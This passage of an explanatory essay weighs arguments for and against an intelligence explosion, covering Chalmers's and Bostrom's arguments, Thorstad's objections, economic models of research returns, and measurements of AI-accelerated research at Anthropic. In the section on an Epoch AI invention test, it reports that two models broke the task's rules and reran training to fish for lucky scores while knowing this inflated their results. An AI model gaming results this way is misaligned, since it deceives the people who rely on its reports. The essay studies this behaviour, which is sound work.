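The trillion figure depends on the mix of questions. If someone gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happened, their forecasts would look suspect, since the chance of that would be only about 5 percent if the forecasts were right. So it is possible to catch people who exaggerate small risks, if they forecast enough of them. The harder problem, again, is that a good record on 300 floods and bank failures might be little evidence of how well someone forecasts AI.

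Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, since they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify doing so.

That is a defensible rule for politics, but it doesn't remove the need for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast about the same unprecedented event when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that the same uncertainty means policies should also help if the risk is high.

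Conditional forecasts can be useful even when the absolute probabilities are inaccurate. The expert panel's median estimate of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the panelists exaggerated both risks by the same factor, the ratio is still right, and governments have a reason to monitor the pace of progress. The ratio is also a judgment that isn't based on past cases, but people can at least debate the reasons for it.

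A rough range is sometimes enough for a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about one year of the world's output, and a precaution would cut its probability by a tenth. If the precaution costs $10 billion, it is worth buying as long as the risk is above 0.1 percent. The tournament's superforecasters (0.38 percent) and AI experts (3 percent) both put the risk above that, so the decision doesn't depend on which group is right. If the precaution costs $100 billion, the threshold is 1 percent, and only the experts' estimate would justify buying it.

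Narayanan and Kapoor worry that when the stakes are high enough, even a tiny risk can justify enormous costs. Some people count extinction as the loss of all future generations, thousands of times worse than losing $100 trillion, and for them a one-in-a-million risk can be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A government would most need to know whether the risk is 3 percent or 0.03 percent when it is considering expensive restrictions on AI, and forecasters' track records can't yet show which is closer.

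## Philosophical arguments for and against the singularity

In 2010, Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to choose a premise to reject. A survey respondent, by contrast, can give an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance without saying which step of the reasoning they doubt.

### Chalmers's premises

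Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. People will create AI before long, unless a "defeater" prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.
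4. Therefore, unless a defeater prevents it, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument allows a much slower transition than most advocates expect. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Disasters such as nuclear war could do this, as could a shortage of energy or money. People could also decide against building such machines, or an AI+ could work out that a smarter successor would be bad for it. Chalmers considers such unwillingness the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen. Someone who expects a permanent and effective ban on advanced AI could accept the whole argument and still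 expect no superintelligence.

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Premise 2 depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent people. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since making a simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expects AI+ to follow.

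Premise 3 contains the intelligence explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: any gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, it can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one sort of machine, and only long enough to reach superintelligence.

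The thesis could fail through diminishing returns, depending on how quickly they diminish. If each gain is half as large as the last, progress soon stops, but if each is 95 percent as large (10 percent, 9.5 percent, about 9 percent, and so on), capability levels off at about seven times the starting level.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on a measure of intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about, such as scientific skill. Systems that program better would write systems that program better still. Chalmers leaves partly open whether they would also become better at science,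 war or diplomacy.

In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. By his count, four endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and about seven rejected it. He was a little disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the argument might depend on it.

The same reply by Chalmers includes a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. These answers are reasonable, and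 they show that an argument of Good's form fails without a reason to think that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

### Bostrom's rate equation

Chalmers's argument says little about speed. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, approaches the speed of the transition with a simple equation:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence to the system. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the developers and the outside world. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. After that, each gain in intelligence noticeably increases the effort going into the next one.

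What happens then depends on recalcitrance. The table assumes that the system does all its own design work, that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and that the first doubling takes one year.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | The next three doublings take | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 2, 4 and 8 years | 1,023 years | Steady |
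| rises by 41% | 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years | 75 years | Faster than steady, slower than exponential |
| stays the same | 1, 1 and 1 year | 10 years | Exponential |
| halves | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | just under 2 years | Hyperbolic |

In the top row, a system with twice the intelligence does twice the work on a problem that is twice as hard, so it gains the same amount each year. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them would fit into two years.

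Bostrom's own example describes hyperbolic growth. Before the crossover, a constant amount of outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months, which he considers roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. This implies that recalcitrance halves with each doubling. Once the system's own work matches everyone else's, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, the second about five, and the third less than three. Capability reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom doesn't expect this to happen, since physical limits would intervene, and he offers the example only as an illustration. He also calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance.

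Some growth patterns fall between the exponential and hyperbolic rows. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a system whose percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of its capability. Its capability outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite.

Bostrom thought an AI system might well become easier to improve around the human level of intelligence, and that its developers would work harder once it showed promise. He therefore expected the transition to superintelligence to take days, months or a few years, although he did not rule out decades.

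### How large an explosion?

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to advocates' hypothesis that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that this hypothesis is false.

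His opponents mostly defend a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and a co-author, separates a strong version from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improving AI could credibly cause changes that matter for safety within a short time.

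Ten years of AI progress in one year, followed by a slowdown, is a rough standard for a burst that would matter, because governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the usual time to respond. Thorstad's five objections vary widely in how strongly they count against a burst of this size.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six arguments that a singularity is possible but unlikely. Yampolskiy (2017) considered the same six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* and came to similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely.

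### An extraordinary claim

Thorstad first argues that sustained growth at an ever-increasing rate is so unusual that predicting it requires very strong evidence, and that without such evidence the prediction deserves low credence. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated this accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Bostrom concedes that a transition as fast as the one he expects has no precedent "outside myth and religion".

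Population growth only partly supports Thorstad's argument. Forethought cites research by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size over most of the last million years. The hyperbolic model described population growth fairly well up to the 1960s, though its forecast for 2026 was badly wrong. A model of AI progress could likewise correctly predict a huge rise and then fail as the system nears some limit.

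The burden of proof also depends on the size of the claim. Ten years of progress in one year is a much less extraordinary claim than growth that continues until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Advocates of a short burst therefore need less positive evidence, though they still need some.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones go first and each later catch takes longer. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but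 each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort at the end as at the start.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. That seems right, but machines could change how much research gets done, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty or the amount of research grows faster.

The chip figures illustrate this. If performance doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in difficulty means that each doubling required roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. Chips don't do research, but if they did, and twice the performance meant twice the research, effort would rise by 100 percent per doubling while difficulty rose by 14 percent, and progress would accelerate. If twice the performance meant only 10 percent more research, progress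 would slow. Economists have tried to measure the corresponding figures for AI, which may be quite different from those for chips.

The effect of diminishing returns also depends on the number of doublings. At 14 percent per doubling, three doublings make the problem about 50 percent harder, and twenty make it about fifteen times harder. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. So this objection is mainly a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis. It would also rule out a short burst, but only if ideas for improving AI run out much faster than ideas for improving chips did.

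### Bottlenecks

Thorstad argues, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If developing a new AI system takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly, the other ten days remain, so development becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad himself suggests that the slow parts may include mining materials, building factories and supplying large amounts of energy. He adds that computer scientists have worked on some algorithms for so long that there may be little room left to improve them.

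*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, responds to Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks and argues that none is likely to be a significant obstacle. Defenders of a burst need only the weaker claim that bottlenecks would still allow a large speedup. In Thorstad's example, the bottleneck limits progress to ten times its old speed, so ten years of progress would take one year. If AI could speed up only half the work, progress could at most double in speed, which would be too little to count as a burst. The bottleneck objection can therefore count against either claim, depending on how much of the work AI can't speed up.

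A minimum development time for each generation of AI would, almost by itself, prevent infinite growth, but it would still allow enormous change. Forethought calls the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once the "generation time", and shows that capability can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose that each generation takes six months to develop, and that the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times, and so on. Capability never becomes infinite, but after five generations, or two and a half years, it has risen more than 30,000-fold.

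### Physical limits

Finite resources and the laws of physics eventually limit the growth of any technology. Thorstad points to the smallest transistors, which are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Engineers can't push much more energy through a circuit without overheating it, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Chalmers replies that human intelligence is probably nowhere near the limit. He sees no reason why evolution would have stopped just short of the most intelligent system that physics permits. He accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+.

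Chalmers also argues that even if the human brain's algorithms are already close to the best possible, machines could still be faster and more numerous than people. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Its algorithms might be no better than a human brain's, but its effect on the world would be close to that of a superintelligence.

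Physical limits rule out unlimited growth, but almost nobody defends that idea. They would rule out a short burst of growth only if they lay just slightly above the abilities of the first AI systems that can do research, and Thorstad gives no reason to think they do. His evidence about transistors concerns one way of making computers faster. It doesn't cover better software or building more chips of the present kind, though either could run into a bottleneck.

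### More hardware for a little more intelligence

Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. Thorstad notes that if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, but few people would say they had. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

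Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and neither description is more correct. For an intelligence explosion, the useful scale would measure how much AI research a system can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure. The Elo example also doesn't explain away the linear gains in weather forecasting or protein folding.

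A better reply doesn't require measuring intelligence. Forethought explains that many recent models of self-improving AI start with an AI that can do research as well as a person and then track how efficiently it runs. If researchers find a way to run it with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which doubles the research workforce without making any individual more intelligent. Forethought calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

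This reply assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much research. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a critic objected that running two AI systems in parallel is nothing like hiring two researchers, because people bring different ideas and training, while the copies are identical. Davidson's co-author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a top lab. Copies of Ava could retrain and think of new ideas, whereas a lab that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a couple of extra Avas would help about as much as one would hope, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with her blind spots in everything it did.

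Both sides may be right, for different numbers of copies. The critic's objection gets stronger as the workforce grows, so it is a bigger problem for sustained growth than for a short burst. But if the benefit of extra copies fell off quickly, so that a thousand did only twice the work of ten, even a short burst would be hard to start. Unlike limits set by the laws of physics, these diminishing returns could take effect at the very beginning. Along with bottlenecks, they are the most serious challenge to the weak version of the hypothesis.

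### The evidence from Turing and from chips

Thorstad's five objections put the burden on advocates to produce strong evidence. He then argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has done so.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. A small difference in design ability can therefore lead to a large difference in what someone designs.

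Thorstad raises several good objections to Chalmers's Turing example. Turing worked when computing was new and the easiest discoveries were still available, so the example is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. If Chalmers talked only about design ability, as he does elsewhere in the paper, the difference between Turing and an average person would no longer look small, and it wouldn't be obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves.

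That leaves the proportionality thesis with little support, but it is not evidence against the thesis. Chalmers himself says he has no knockdown argument.

Bostrom describes several ways in which a system that had just reached the human level might improve quickly. It could read the entire Library of Congress in a few weeks, or its owners could buy it more computers. Programmers might also have been missing a single insight that, once found, would take the system from below the human level to far above it. Thorstad considers the first two scenarios plausible but too limited to produce a superintelligence. He says the third only restates the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

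Reading a library and buying more computers are one-off gains, so they can't sustain growth over many generations, though they might be enough for a short burst. The history of AI has since weakened Bostrom's reading example, which assumed a system that reached roughly human ability before it had absorbed much human knowledge. Developers have instead trained language models on a large part of the internet from the start, which uses up most of that gain. Bostrom foresaw a similar problem with hardware. The owners of a program that runs on a personal computer could give it thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, but a program that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up.

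Finally, Thorstad criticizes Bostrom's hyperbolic example for assuming that roughly constant effort has kept doubling the capability of computers. In fact, the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing, that that of intelligence must have increased even more, and that Bostrom's equation would then not give even exponential growth.

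Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion about hardware doesn't follow. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit, while the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for one doubling. The doubling around 2014 took eighteen times as much effort as the one around 1971, but it added more than a million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor fell enormously. If transistors were a fair measure of intelligence, and a system's design effort rose in step with them, Bostrom's equation would still give faster-than-exponential growth after Thorstad's correction.

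Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware. If every doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence, then each unit took eighteen times as much effort at the end of the period as at the beginning, so recalcitrance rose and growth would eventually slow down. Whether the 43 years of chip design support Bostrom or Thorstad depends on the scale used for intelligence. Transistor counts can't show which scale is right, because they don't measure how much AI research a machine could do.

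## Economic models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Economists can avoid choosing a scale for intelligence. They look at how much research AI systems do, and at whether better systems do enough extra research to stop progress from slowing down. Their standard model, which goes back to Paul Romer and Charles Jones, has two parameters:

*Rate of improvement in A = R^λ × A^φ*

For AI, *A* is the level of software, usually measured by how little computing power it needs for a given performance, so doubling *A* halves the computing power needed. *R* is research effort.

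The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress only 52 percent faster, because people duplicate one another's work. The argument over a lab staffed by copies of Ava is in effect about λ for identical researchers. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 0.5, doubling *A* makes improvements come 41 percent faster in absolute terms, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so with the same research effort it takes 41 percent longer.

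If AI does all the research, more efficient software means more AI researchers, as in Forethought's "labour explosion". *R* then grows in step with *A*, and the rate of improvement becomes A^(λ+φ). The percentage growth rate rises over time only if λ + φ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) being greater than 1. That ratio is the returns to research effort, which is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

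| | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Returns to research effort | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% quicker | about 11% slower |
| Time for 3 doublings, if the first takes 1 month | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| Time for 10 doublings, if the first takes 1 month | 7.5 months | 17 months |

In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the process. In the right-hand column, growth gradually slows. But the two cases hardly differ over the first three doublings, and even the slower one produces a thousandfold improvement in under a year and a half. Over a short burst, the initial speed matters more than whether returns are above or below the threshold.

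### Estimates of the returns

The chip figures that Thorstad used against the singularity hypothesis come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). They measured research productivity, the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces, and found it falling in almost every area they studied. They estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

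The model already includes falling research productivity whenever φ is below 1. For chips, research effort rose eighteenfold, or slightly more than four doublings, while performance doubled about 21 times, so the returns were about five. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply returns of only about a third. Software would be far above the threshold if it behaved like chips, but far below it if it behaved like the whole economy.

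Estimates for software fall between the two. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns of roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 87 percent longer than the last when returns are 0.4, and 26 percent less time when they are 3.6.

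Davidson and Houlden, two of the more sympathetic analysts of the software explosion hypothesis, combined this range with guesses about how much AI would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These percentages are judgments, because nobody has observed any of the three inputs in an AI lab that runs without people.

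The estimates of returns are weak mainly because computing power has grown along with the research workforce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. It used this method to estimate that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year, which is about 2.6 doublings. Suppose that the number of researchers doubled every year over the same period and the computing power for their experiments tripled (both figures are invented). If the researchers alone caused the improvement, the returns are 2.6. But if people and computing power contribute equally, doubling the researchers alone produces only one doubling of efficiency. The same data could therefore imply returns well above the threshold or exactly at it.

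### Running out of experiments

In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers rises quickly while the number of chips stays about the same. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. The table assumes that the two inputs matter equally at the start and that computing power for experiments stays fixed.

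| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion however many AI researchers there were. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power and labor are substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that accounts for the size of state-of-the-art models.

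The two models differ on what counts as an experiment. Suppose a lab gets ten times as much computing power, but the best models also take ten times as much to train. The lab can run ten times as many small experiments, but only the same number of full-sized ones. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, the baseline model is more accurate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to.

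Four companies over eleven years give at most 44 yearly observations, which is very little data for choosing between models. People also did nearly all the research in that period. AI systems doing research might be better than people at getting results from small experiments, or might waste computing power on bad ones.

Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms can directly affect how easy it is to find further ones. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, so it does more of the research. A shortage of data or computing power for training could weaken the second loop, and so could a shortage of people if AI can help with only some of the work.

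The share of research tasks that only people can do might shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with one parameter for how much research AI does per unit of computing power and another for how fast that share falls. If the second parameter is 0.5, each doubling of the technology cuts the share by 29 percent. A lab that needed people for half of its tasks would need them for only 1.6 percent after ten doublings. The model leaves out computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show that progress would get that far.

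### The wider economy

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs in national statistics that AI was already setting off explosive growth. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if computing can easily replace other inputs. As computing gets cheaper, businesses use more of it, and its share of the economy rises until almost everything depends on an input that keeps improving. His tests therefore included whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether information technology was taking a larger share of capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and at the rate of change in the others, a singularity was about a century or more away.

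His data predate the spread of large language models, so they provide little evidence about 2026. The tests would also give a late warning, because an AI company could speed up its own research enormously before other businesses had bought enough of the resulting systems to affect national productivity.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considered whether AI that could replace human workers would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The main argument that it would is that companies can build more AI workers, unlike human ones. Higher output pays for more AI workers, who produce still more output and also come up with new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They called explosive growth plausible, but considered regulation and physical bottlenecks serious enough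 to make high confidence unwarranted. Their conclusion is conditional on AI being able to do nearly every job, which is a much higher bar than being able to do AI research.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

Since Nordhaus wrote, companies have begun to use AI for much of their research, so evaluators can try to measure the effect directly. The best attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

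Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that October, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

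A doubling of speed would not by itself show that AI was doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on the same index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A good new training method can therefore nearly double the pace without any feedback loop. METR's comparison period begins around then, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

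METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers mostly can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

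#### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

1. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If each had been supplying half of the growth, and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software had been supplying two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra allows for anything from two to three.
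2. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labor has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten.

Cotra compares a tenfold boost to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less. Anthropic employees have informally reported about a twelvefold boost from internal models, though people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

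The result depends heavily on the second step. In the table above, an elasticity of 0.5 means that no amount of labor could more than double research output without more experiments. Cotra's first step mostly requires more than a doubling. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, computing power and labor are probably not such strong complements. That inference fails if Anthropic also increased its computing power for experiments unusually fast, which METR's finding about training compute does not rule out.

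The most useful evidence on the first step comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote on December 4 that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If software accounts for most of the growth, the speedup was probably towards the lower end of Cotra's range. Kaplan added that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders may have attributed gains from better algorithms to computing power. But he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that experiments could still become a bottleneck.

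Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released its own curve a month earlier. These curves let outsiders follow one part of AI progress without relying on benchmarks, but they leave out the gains from reinforcement learning.

#### The company's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold.

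*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had published a document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the decision concerns where the company's research is heading, not a single model. The decision is therefore partly a forecast by people with unusually good information, and it adds less to METR's measurement than the word "met" suggests.

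METR thinks Anthropic may have been late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the evidence as showing that the company has crossed it. These assessments concern a doubling of progress, which is less than the tripling that METR's pilot survey asked about.

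### A test of invention

METR measured what people and AI achieve together. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could make a discovery without people. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently solved this problem with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

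Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the gain in the human paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of that gain, but its method slowed training down. After correcting for this and for tricks that broke the task's rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

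Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their private reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the numbers, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that let such models do research on their own would need people to check every result, and the time those people had for checking would become the bottleneck.

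Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so they could not take the same test. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea is still hard for these models even when they can recall it.

The test used only one problem, and the human solution was a demanding standard because researchers publish the ideas that work. Many competent people given the same budget might also have found nothing. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are also no longer the best models. The result is good evidence that AI could not reliably do a whole research project in mid-2026, but it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up projects that people direct.

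### When a faster pace would sustain itself

The difference between the Anthropic and Epoch AI results matters for the singularity hypothesis because AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a self-sustaining loop. Suppose AI makes a company's researchers ten times as productive, and the boost then stays at ten. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, progress immediately becomes four times as fast. But each time the software becomes twice as good, the next doubling takes 41 percent longer. After four doublings, the software is sixteen times better and the company is back to its old pace, leaving aside any growth in its staff and chips.

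The faster pace would last only if each doubling of the software raised research effort by about 78 percent. Running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips would be more than enough if AI could do all the work. If φ is 0.25, the required increase is 138 percent, and twice as many AI researchers would not be enough.

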